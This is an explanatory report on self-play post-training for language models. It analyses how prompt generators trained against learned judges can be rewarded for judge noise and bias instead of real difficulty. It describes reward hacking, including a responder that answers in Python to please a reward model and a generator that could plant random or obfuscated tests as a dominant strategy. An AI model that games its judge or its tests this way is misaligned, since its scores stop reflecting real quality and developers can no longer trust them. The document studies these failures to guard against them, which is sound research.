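# Prompt generators that exploit the reward model instead of challenging the responder

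## How a prompt generator is trained against a learned judge

After a large language model learns to predict text, developers train it to be an assistant that follows instructions, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a scorer rates the answer, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rated answers more likely. A program can check the answer to a sum or a coding task, but not an essay or a piece of advice, so for those developers use a learned judge, a second model whose scores stand in for human judgement.

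People usually write or collect training prompts in advance. Since 2024, several research groups have tried having a language model write them during training and rewarding it for prompts that look hard or informative. Many of these systems use the learned judge's scores to decide which prompts look hard. Because learned judges make mistakes, the generator can get as much reward for a prompt the judge scores wrongly as for one that really is difficult.

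Papers call the prompt-writing side the creator, challenger or proposer, and the answering side the solver, reasoner or (confusingly) generator. This report uses the plainer terms "prompt generator" and "responder". The generator reward is the number the prompt generator receives for a prompt, and a prompt's measured difficulty is how hard it appears from the judge's scores.

### One round of training

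Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, set out the loop in a simple form. A round goes like this:

1. The prompt generator writes a batch of prompts.
2. The responder samples several answers to each prompt. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
3. The learned judge scores every answer.
4. An update to the responder makes answers that beat the average for their own prompt more likely, and the others less likely.
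5. The prompt generator earns a reward computed from the same scores, and an update makes well-paid kinds of prompt more likely.

R(q, a) is the judge's score of answer a to prompt q, and V(q) is the average score over the sampled answers. Step 4 uses the advantage, R(q, a) − V(q). If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, then V(q) is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. This comparison within a group comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores.

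In Language Self-Play, Kuba and colleagues use one model as both prompt generator and responder, and the judge stays fixed. The model acts as the prompt generator when it is instructed to write an input that will stress-test another model. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two roles separate and also trains the judge. Training alternates between five steps for the prompt generator, fifteen for the responder, and then eight for the judge.

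### Two kinds of learned judge

A reward model is a language model with an output that is a single number. To fit one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that answer y⁺ beats answer y⁻ at

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

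Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the judge's weights to minimize −log P over all the pairs. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Chu and colleagues train their judge with exactly this loss, but their pairs come from inside the loop instead of from people.

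The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves it unchanged. These comparisons therefore train a reward model to rank the answers to a single prompt. They do not directly train it to make scores comparable across prompts, yet some generator rewards rely on a 0.3 on one prompt and a 0.8 on another meaning that the first prompt is harder.

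An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written grading instructions. Under a typical set, included in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge must give the output an integer score from 0 to 9, put faithful execution of the instruction first, and treat any output crafted to attract a high score as very poor. Other judges use a checklist. In the scheme that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67.

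Reward models and LLM judges overlap in practice. A language model can label the comparison pairs used to train a reward model, or it can supply the rewards directly (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey). An LLM judge is easy to set up because it needs no new comparison data, but it has known weaknesses. These include formatting preferences and a bias toward long answers (Huang, Liu and colleagues, *G-Zero*, 2026). *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) adds that a judge without a reference answer measures how plausible an answer is, which doesn't always match whether it is correct.

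### Preference pairs and the KL penalty

A common variant of step 4 uses only two answers per prompt. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues present a system called eva in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), which also appeared at the ICML conference as *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In one version of eva, the responder samples several answers and the judge scores them. The best and worst answers then form a preference pair, with the best labeled "chosen" and the worst "rejected". With the scores above, the 0.9 answer would be chosen and the 0.1 answer rejected.

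The responder then learns from the pair through direct preference optimization (DPO), which reuses the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model inside the update. DPO replaces r with β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π is the responder's probability for the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. The pair's label is only as reliable as the two scores that determine it. Chu and colleagues therefore avoid labelling pairs by judge score, because this risks reinforcing the judge's biases.

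The frozen copy also appears in the KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With the penalty, training maximizes

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty for a single answer is β log(π/π_ref). If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.23 points of score. If the answer gains less than that from the judge, making it ten times as likely is not worthwhile. DPO builds in the same restraint through β and the ratio to the frozen copy.

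Kuba and colleagues apply the penalty to the prompt generator as well, because without it the generator can drift into meaningless adversarial strings. Some recipes omit it, as Huang and colleagues do in the GRPO step that trains G-Zero's prompt generator. Even when used, the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so a fluent, ordinary-looking prompt that the judge happens to score badly incurs almost no penalty.

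### Why fixed prompt sets stop teaching

Training a prompt generator is more complicated than using a fixed list of prompts, and the case for it starts from the advantage formula. Suppose the responder has improved until all its answers to a prompt score 0.9. Every advantage is then zero, so training on that prompt no longer changes the responder. The same happens when every answer scores 0.1. As training goes on, the responder's answers score uniformly high on more of the prompts in a fixed set, and Ye and colleagues argue that learning stops once the model has saturated the set. In their runs, training longer on the same prompts did not match the gains from new prompts.

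*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) argues that an LLM judge can only tell answers apart if the prompt draws out answers that differ in quality, which fixed prompt collections don't guarantee. Human-written prompts are also limited in number and complexity, a shortage that Kuba and colleagues set out to remove.

Training needs prompts on which the responder's answers really differ in quality, but a prompt generator is rewarded for prompts on which the judge's scores follow a particular pattern.

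### Three generator rewards

The **low average score** reward gives the generator −V(q), where V(q) is the judge's average score for the responder's answers to prompt q. The responder is trained to raise this score and the generator to lower it. Language Self-Play, in its basic form, uses this reward, and Chu and colleagues use 1 − V(q), which ranks prompts identically. A prompt whose answers average 0.15 gets a reward of −0.15, which is higher than the −0.85 for a prompt whose answers average 0.85. The reward does not distinguish a prompt that is hard to answer well from one that nobody could answer.

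The **spread score** rewards a prompt for the gap between the best judge score among the sampled answers and either the worst score (max − min) or the average (max − mean). Ye and colleagues derive it from regret, the gap between what the responder earns on a prompt and what the best possible responder would earn. Since the best possible responder isn't available, they use the top-scoring answer in the sample instead. They use max − min when the responder trains on answers generated beforehand and max − mean when it trains on fresh ones. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, max − min is 0.8 and max − mean is 0.4.

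**Target band** pays most for prompts on which the responder succeeds about half the time. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the success rate. The reward is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.4 at p = 0.8, and 0 when the responder always succeeds or always fails. Other curves have the same peak. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a bell-shaped function of the variance in correctness, which still pays about 0.67 at p = 0.8.

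Both of these target-band systems, R-Zero and SPICE, compute p without a learned judge. R-Zero counts how many answers agree with the most common one, and SPICE uses a rule to check answers against one extracted from a document. With a learned judge, p becomes the share of answers that score above a pass mark, so the judge's errors enter the formula through p.

The rewards disagree about which prompts are best. The table gives four invented prompts, with a pass mark of 0.5 for the target band.

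| Prompt and judge scores | −V(q) | Max − min | Max − mean | Target band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B: 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 |
| C: 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| D: 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Selecting for a low average score favors prompt A, where every answer scored poorly. Selecting for max − min or for the target band favors B. Selecting for max − mean narrowly favors C, where one answer scored well above the rest.

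Working systems add penalties to these formulas. Chu and colleagues reduce the reward for prompts whose wording overlaps with others in the batch, and give malformed output a negative reward. R-Zero has similar rules. These penalties catch copies and broken formatting, but they don't check whether the judge's scores were right.

Measured difficulty also depends on luck, even when every score is correct, because it is estimated from a handful of answers. *R-Zero* keeps a question when three to seven of ten answers agree with the majority. If the same limits were applied to passes and failures, a prompt with a true pass rate of 20% would fall inside them about a third of the time. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) similarly notes that in groups of eight attempts, a very small success rate looks the same as zero.

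### Training the generator or selecting prompts

Step 5 comes in two forms. In Language Self-Play, J-Zero, R-Zero and SPICE, the generator reward is used in a gradient update that changes the prompt-writing model itself. Language Self-Play gives each prompt an advantage equal to the batch average of V minus the prompt's own V(q). The four prompts in the table have an average V of about 0.49, so A gets an advantage of +0.34 and D gets −0.36. The update makes the model more likely to write prompts like A.

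Eva instead computes the spread score of every prompt in the current set, samples prompts in proportion to those scores, and has a language model write variations on them. With max − min as the score, B is eight times as likely as A to enter the sample. Eva does not update the rewriting model by gradient. Ye and colleagues avoided direct gradient ascent on regret because it can make training unstable. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) also selects questions without training the question writer, using the R-Zero formula with nine answers per question. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, one language model compares pairs of answers to find prompts that have become too easy, then rewrites those prompts to be more demanding.

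Some systems use both the average and the spread of the same judge's scores. Chu and colleagues train the generator to write prompts with a low average score, have it write a larger pool, and keep the prompts whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

The choice between gradient updates and selection affects how a feature that happens to raise the reward spreads. A gradient update can make the generator more likely to produce that feature, even in prompts on new subjects. Under selection, the feature survives only in the prompts that had it and in later prompts rewritten from them. It probably spreads more slowly this way, but both methods favor the prompts with the highest generator reward.

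### Hard prompt or bad score?

In their formal account, Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle whose scores are true and which stays fixed throughout training. Under that assumption, a large spread score means a large difference in quality, apart from sampling luck. They acknowledge that eva can produce prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, and suggest retraining the reward model as eva runs.

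Without the oracle, we can't tell why prompt B's answers scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The responder may have written two good answers and two poor ones, which would make B excellent training material. Or it may have written four answers of about equal quality, and the judge marked two of them down for their layout. The scores, and therefore the generator's reward, are the same in both cases. Similarly, prompt A's low scores could come from a demanding task, a question that makes no sense, or a judge that is harsh on that whole type of request. A version of this problem exists even in R-Zero, which has no learned judge. Huang and colleagues remark that very low agreement between answers often points to an ambiguous or ill-posed question.

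A prompt generator's reward is calculated from the judge's scores, so a high reward can be evidence of a hard prompt or of a bad score. No formula can recover information that the scores lack. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of how the judge errs, or a check from outside the training loop.

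## How judge errors become generator reward

Judges make more than one kind of mistake, and each generator reward responds to some kinds and ignores others. To trace the effects, split the score that the judge gives answer y to prompt x into three parts:

R(x, y) = Q(x, y) + b(x) + e(x, y)

Q(x, y) is the true quality of the answer on the judge's intended scale. The second term, b(x), is prompt-level bias, which shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. If a judge takes 0.4 off the score of every answer to a question about tax law, b(x) is −0.4 for those questions.

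The last term, e(x, y), is judge noise, which is error that varies between answers to the same prompt and is unrelated to their quality. The judge doesn't have to behave randomly to produce it. For example, a judge that scores bullet points higher adds noise when some answers use them and others don't. The average error across a prompt's answers belongs to b(x), so the noise averages zero over those answers. Its typical size is the standard deviation s(x).

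### Why bias can survive the judge's training

The Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the bias b(x), which depends only on the prompt, cancels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward-model score is not a probability that the answer is correct. Calibrated confidence requires a further step that converts scores into probabilities. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so b(x) is unlikely to be arbitrary, but nothing in the loss corrects it.

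*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows training pairs whose answers come from different prompts. It models answer quality as having its own mean and variance for each prompt, and shows that, on average, two answers to different prompts differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt. Its reason for using cross-prompt pairs is that larger differences are easier to label correctly. Cross-prompt pairs would also carry some information about b(x), which same-prompt pairs lack entirely.

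A judge's bias affects a prompt generator's reward only if it is uneven across prompts. Language Self-Play compares each prompt with the batch average, so scoring every response 0.4 too low changes nothing. But if the judge is too harsh by 0.4 only on tax law, those prompts look harder than they are, and the generator is rewarded for writing them.

### Spread scores reward noise

Suppose that the true quality of the responder's answers to a prompt has standard deviation d(x), and that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. Their variances then add, so the scores have standard deviation √(d(x)² + s(x)²). Among six draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest lie 2.534 standard deviations apart on average. For six answers, therefore,

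expected max − min = 2.534 × √(d(x)² + s(x)²).

The bias b(x) cancels because it shifts the highest and lowest scores equally. The noise remains, and a unit of noise variance raises the spread score as much as a unit of real variance in quality.

This example uses two invented prompts, A and B, which are unrelated to the four in the earlier table. The answers to A differ in quality, and the judge scores them fairly accurately. The answers to B are all about equally good, but the judge makes large errors when scoring them.

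| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality, d(x) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of judge noise, s(x) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Expected spread score, max − min | 2.65 | 3.05 |
| Expected real spread | 2.53 | 0.25 |

B has the higher spread score, although A's real spread is ten times B's. Max − mean gives the same order, with expected values of 1.32 for A and 1.53 for B, because its expected value is exactly half that of the spread score.

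The scores from any six answers will vary around these expected values, and A would still score higher than B about four times in ten. A system like eva, which samples prompts in proportion to their spread scores, would still sometimes draw A. If the pool held only these two prompts, eva would draw B one time in eleven using the real spreads, but slightly more than half the time using the expected spread scores.

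Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't solve this. The expected range grows by the same factor for both prompts, so B's stays 15% larger, and B has the larger measured range more often because chance affects the comparison less. With twenty answers each, B would have the larger range about 70% of the time.

B ranks ahead because the judge is noisier on B than on A. If the judge were as noisy on A as it is on B, A's expected spread score would be 3.96 and A would win comfortably. Equal noise on every prompt makes the ranking less reliable but doesn't change the expected order. For B to overtake A in this example, the noise on B has to be large, above about 1.04, which is slightly more than the standard deviation of A's true quality. The example shows that the formula allows this outcome, but whether real judges are this uneven has to be tested empirically.

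The threshold falls as the responder improves, because once its answers to most prompts are uniformly good, d(x) is small nearly everywhere. If the best remaining prompt has a real standard deviation of 0.3 and noise of 0.3, a prompt with no real differences between answers needs noise of only about 0.42 to overtake it. A frozen judge's noise has no reason to shrink as the responder improves.

Chu and colleagues select training tasks by the standard deviation of the judge's scores, assuming that a high standard deviation means the answers vary substantially in quality. They support this choice with a theorem from work on reasoning tasks, which gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on a task in terms of the variance of its rewards. That variance reflects differences in correctness when a program checks the answers, but a learned judge also adds noise to it, so the extra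 expected improvement may be in the scores and not in the quality of the answers.

Ye and colleagues compared several of these measures in one round of eva each, using Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. The resulting models reached win rates of 60.1% with max − min, 60.0% with max − mean and 57.5% with uniform selection. The first two measures beat uniform selection, so they presumably tracked something real on those prompts. Variance did worse than uniform selection, at 54.8%, which is unexpected because all three measures rank prompts in the same order if scores are normally distributed. One possible reason is that variance weights the extremes more heavily. It would make B 33% more likely than A to enter the sample, compared with 15% for max − min. Ye and colleagues caution that noisy or unlearnable prompts may hinder learning, but they did not measure judge noise, so the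 result doesn't show that noise caused the lower win rate.

A preference pair made from B's highest- and lowest-scored responses would be nearly random with respect to quality, and such pairs can accumulate over rounds of training.

### One answer that exploits the judge

Some judge errors come from a specific habit of the responder, although it is convenient to assume that errors are normally distributed. When Kuba and colleagues used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, they often saw the responder learn to answer most queries in Python, even where code clearly didn't help, because the reward model scored such answers highly.

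At an early stage of this, a judge might score five of six equally good answers to a prompt at 0.5 and the sixth, which happens to be in Python, at 0.9. Only the 0.9 is wrong, but it raises max − min from 0 to 0.4 and max − mean from 0 to 0.33. The low-average reward falls slightly because the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

By the definitions above, this error is judge noise, since it differs between answers and is unrelated to their quality. But it isn't random, and training on the scores makes Python answers more common. Max − min stays at 0.4 until all six answers use Python, while max − mean falls steadily as more of them do. Once all six use Python, every score is 0.9 and both measures return to zero. The error is now the same for every answer, so it has become prompt-level bias. A generator trained on a spread score would then earn nothing more from this prompt, and would earn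 more from prompts where only some answers trigger an error.

### The low-average reward and prompt-level bias

Write m(x) for the average true quality of the answers to a prompt. The low-average reward is then

−V(x) = −m(x) − b(x) − (average noise).

The average noise over n answers has a standard deviation of s(x)/√n. With six answers, this is 0.49 for prompt B, whose scores are very noisy, and 0.12 for prompt A. Over many prompts of the same kind, these errors cancel, so noise gives the generator no steady reward. The bias is the same in every answer, so sampling more answers does not reduce it.

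Suppose the answers to one prompt have an average true quality of 0.5, and the judge scores them without bias. The answers to another prompt average 0.7, but the judge is too harsh and scores them 0.4 lower on average. The judge's averages are then 0.5 and 0.3, so with 1 − V(x) as the reward, the harder prompt earns 0.5 and the easier one earns 0.7. Judging by the reward alone, the responder needs more practice on the easier prompt.

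Noise in the judge's scores matters when a system picks the few prompts with the lowest average scores from a large pool instead of training on all of them. Some prompts will have a low average because the judge happened to score their answers too low, and this selection favours them. The noisier the judge is on a type of prompt, the more often that type will be picked.

Separating bias from noise also depends on using raw scores. Chu and colleagues first pass the judge's output through σ, the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, which maps every score to between 0 and 1 and flattens near both ends, so bias no longer cancels from the spread. Raw scores of 1 and −1 become 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. Adding a bias of 3 to both gives raw scores of 4 and 2, which become 0.98 and 0.88, a gap of 0.10. Prompts on which the judge is very generous or very harsh therefore tend to fail the selection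 by standard deviation, even if their answers differ a lot.

After squeezing, noise no longer averages out. If every answer should get a raw score of 2, the accurate squeezed average is 0.88. If noise raises half the raw scores by 2 and lowers the other half by 2, the squeezed scores become 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. The noise has more than doubled the generator's reward, from 0.12 to 0.26. On a prompt with low raw scores, the same noise would raise the average and reduce the reward.

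### Target bands and the coin-flip judge

Suppose that, under a target-band reward, the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability f, whether the answer is good or bad. If the true pass rate is p, the share that appears to pass is, on average,

p + f(1 − 2p).

The apparent pass rate is always closer to one half than the true rate p, unless p is already one half. A judge that is wrong a fifth of the time (f = 0.2) makes an impossible prompt appear to have a 20% pass rate. At f = 0.5, the judge's verdicts are no better than chance, and every prompt appears to have a pass rate of one half.

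With eight attempts, the coin-flip judge gives the generator an expected reward of about 0.73. The reward is below 1 because the judge doesn't pass exactly four attempts every time. This is still almost twice the 0.39 or so that the generator gets from an accurately judged prompt on which the responder succeeds 20% of the time. More attempts widen the gap. With 32, the expected reward is 0.86 from the coin-flip judge and 0.40 from the accurately judged prompt.

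The same problem occurs with continuous scores. If the true quality of every answer to prompt B is about one point below the pass mark, an accurate judge would pass none of them, but a judge with noise of 1.2 would pass about 20%. Prompt B then earns the same reward, 0.39, as a prompt that the responder can actually solve one time in five.

Prompt-level bias can raise or lower this reward. If four answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the pass mark is 0.5, all of them pass and the prompt earns nothing. If the judge scores each answer 0.25 too low, only two pass and the prompt earns the maximum reward of 1. The same bias would lower the reward for a prompt whose true pass rate was already one half.

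*SCOPE* (2026) describes a self-play system for open-ended tasks with a slightly different kind of target band. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a checklist for each task from a source document and grades the answers against it. The reward peaks when the average checklist score is one half, and the system later discards tasks whose average falls outside 0.2 to 0.8. Averaging removes much of the noise, so bias is the greater concern, as it is for the low-average reward. A task would also have the ideal average if every answer met exactly half the criteria, but a responder trained by GRPO could learn nothing from it because the scores wouldn't differ.

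### Which errors raise which reward

The table lists these effects for raw scores and for a target band based on the share of answers that pass. "Raises" means the error makes the generator's expected reward higher than it would be with an accurate judge.

| Judge error | Low average | Spread score | Target band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | No effect | Raises | Raises, unless half the answers truly pass |
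| Inflated scores for all answers | Lowers | No effect | Raises if too few truly pass |
| Deflated scores for all answers | Raises | No effect | Raises if too many truly pass |
| One inflated answer | Lowers slightly | Raises | Raises if it alone appears to pass |
| Same score for every answer | Raises if that score is too low | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |

Every column contains an error that raises the reward. A generator rewarded for a low average score gains nothing from noise but can gain from harshness, and the opposite holds if the reward is based on spread. Systems that use both measures, such as J-Zero, are open to both errors. In J-Zero, σ limits the combination somewhat, since very deflated scores can't also be widely spread.

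The bottom row describes a judge that cannot tell the answers apart. A spread score or target band then gives the generator no reward for the prompt, even when the answers differ greatly in quality. Training makes the generator less likely to write such prompts, so the responder misses useful practice. This does less harm than training on false differences, but it still makes the generator's prompts depend on which differences the judge can detect.

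### The dominant challenger

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model alternates between planting bugs in a codebase and repairing them, and software tests rather than a learned judge decide whether a repair works. The generator receives −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that is repaired in every attempt or in none. Otherwise it receives 1 minus 1.8 times the share of successful attempts. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a simpler reward of this type as common. It equals 1 minus the solve rate, for tasks with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1.

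These formulas appear to favour the smallest success rate above zero. But with only eight attempts, a very hard bug usually gets no successes at all and earns the penalty. If the true success rate is p, the expected reward in the bug-planting system is

1 − 1.8 × (p + (1 − p)⁸).

The generator's reward peaks at a solve rate of around 0.2 in the paper's plot, though solving the formula directly gives about 0.26. The generator maximizes its reward by writing problems that the responder solves at that rate, whether or not they are worth solving.

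The generator could also fix the success rate itself by writing a test that draws a random number, passes with probability p and fails otherwise. The responder's skill would make no difference, so the generator would earn its best possible reward forever while the responder learned nothing. The paper calls this a dominant strategy. Banning random tests would not prevent it, because the test could compute its "random" number from the text of the submitted code. The same code would then always get the same result, but different attempts would pass or fail as if by chance.

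If the generator can't alter the tests, it could put the random failure into the codebase and obfuscate the surrounding code so that the responder can't find the fault. The responder could still make things worse, so the paper describes this version as strong but not strictly dominant.

With a learned judge, the generator doesn't have to build the random test. If the judge's verdicts on a prompt are unrelated to answer quality, answers still pass at some rate. The generator earns the most reward when that rate is one half under a target band, or about a quarter under the bug-planting formula. The paper argues that a generator, however intelligent, probably couldn't devise the obfuscation strategy without some awareness of its own situation. Finding a judge's weak spots requires no such plan. The generator only has to write varied prompts, some of which the judge scores inaccurately, and the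 update reinforces the ones that earn high reward.

The comparison is limited because many judge errors follow patterns a responder can learn, like the preference for Python, whereas no responder can learn to predict a number derived from scrambled code. As a responder trained on those scores learns the pattern, its answers begin to pass and the prompt's success rate rises above the ideal. The generator keeps its advantage only if the responder cannot learn the errors, or if the generator can find new errors as quickly as the responder learns the old ones.

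It is also unclear how closely generators follow their rewards. When Self-play SWE-RL replaced its difficulty reward with one that only checked whether the bug was valid, the final models were almost as good. The researchers suspect that the generator learns little about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number per bug. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) changed a code-writing self-play system to reward a 50% solve rate, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. Both systems run code to check answers, so neither result tests a learned judge. But a generator that barely learns from real difficulty might also be slow to learn from judge error.

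The bug-planting paper also describes a "tunnel-vision" challenger, which needs no control over the tests. It sticks to one kind of problem and adjusts a single feature, such as the length of the numbers in a multiplication, until the success rate is right. With a learned judge, the generator might instead adjust a feature that changes how reliably the judge scores. For example, it could add vague requirements to a request until about half the answers appeared to meet them.

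### Noise in a deterministic judge

In a reward model, as in the test that derives its result from the submitted code, the noise s(x) describes how the error varies from one answer to another. A reward model normally gives the same score whenever it reads the same prompt and answer, but s(x) can still be large because the responder samples different answers. Getting the same score a hundred times for one text therefore doesn't show that s(x) is zero.

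Suppose six answers to a prompt are equally good, but the judge gives 0.8 to the three with bullet points and 0.4 to the three in plain paragraphs. Rescoring the answers gives the same scores, so the spread score is 0.4 each time, and all of it is judge error. Detecting the error requires comparing different answers and having evidence of their quality from another source, such as a gold judge or a second learned judge with different errors.

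An LLM judge that samples its output may give the same text a 6 and later a 7. Repeated scoring reveals that variation, and averaging the scores reduces it. Averaging does not remove the judge's stable reaction to wording, layout and length, so a developer who measures only the variation between repeats will underestimate s(x), possibly by a lot.

### The noisy-TV problem

Research on curiosity in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem much earlier. A curious agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and it earns reward when the prediction is wrong. This works well if large errors mark places the agent hasn't learned about yet, but it fails if the agent finds something unpredictable, such as a television showing random images, because the error never goes away. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the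 problem to 1991 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, soon after he proposed prediction error as a reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this behaviour as reward hacking, since watching the screen maximizes the reward without adding useful information.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained curious agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and had not seen the problem in the games, so they tested for it in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms and a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically,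 although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training.

A spread score works much like prediction error in the maze. It is high where there is something to learn, but also where the judge's errors make equally good answers look different. The prompt generator also controls what the judge has to score, like an agent holding the television's remote control. *How to Stay Curious* describes how this kind of control defeated one proposed fix. Researchers had limited curiosity to features of the world that the agent could affect, in order to exclude random events elsewhere. The agent could affect a television with a remote control, so the filter did not exclude it.

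The parallel holds even if the judge is deterministic. Burda and colleagues point out that in a fully predictable environment, a poor learning algorithm, an inadequate model or missing information causes "exactly the same problem". A judge with patchy knowledge fits that description. In their experiment, the trouble appeared only after they added a source of noise for the agent to find, so it shows that a reward for unpredictability can go wrong this way, but not how often a training system will come across such a source on its own.

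The first remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so that a screen of random images soon stops earning reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which similarly rewards improvement, tests the idea on a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the squares always show the same thing, and the other half show 200 new random bits at each visit. Because the experimenters chose the randomness, they can calculate that no predictor's error on those squares will fall below about 7.07, and one of their comparison methods uses that figure directly. Developers who train a prompt generator have no such figure, so they don't know how much of a new prompt's spread score is judge noise until they check the scores against another source of judgement.

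## How selecting prompts leads to reward-model overoptimization

Selecting prompts by spread score rewards judge noise. Selecting answers by judge score has a similar, long-studied weakness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's reward-model score kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

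This is overoptimization, in which training keeps raising a learned score after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. The best measurements of it are for answers to a fixed set of prompts. Those measurements and some arithmetic are the reasons to expect it in prompt selection too.

### Measuring overoptimization in responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure the effect without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They defined the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. These "proxies" play the role of the learned reward model in ordinary training. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked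 how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both, the amount of optimization is d = √KL, where KL is the divergence between the optimized answers and the original model's. For best-of-n it has an exact value, log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gold score, measured from a starting point of zero, followed these curves:

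- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In each formula, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, picking from about 12 answers gives the highest gold score. Picking from about 1,400 would give answers no better than the original model's, although their proxy scores would be much higher.

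Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The size of the responder mattered less than one might expect, as responders with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same distance.

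With a KL penalty, the responder reached a higher proxy score at a given distance, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so Gao and colleagues liken its effect on the gold score to early stopping. They add that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it is weak evidence that the penalty is useless in general.

The gold judge in their set-up is itself a reward model, so the experiment can't reveal errors that the judge shares with the proxies, or cases where its scores differ from what people want. All the prompts also came from one fixed distribution.

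### How much optimization the judge's training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the distance the responder may move, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

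√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the budget and log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons, sets the limit on improvement. A budget far below log M misses possible improvement, and one far above it risks optimizing the proxy's errors. The budget should therefore grow slowly, with log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data covered 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each, and the evaluation used 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish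 it from √log M at that size. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favored √log M. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train a responder, so the rule still needs testing in actual reinforcement learning.

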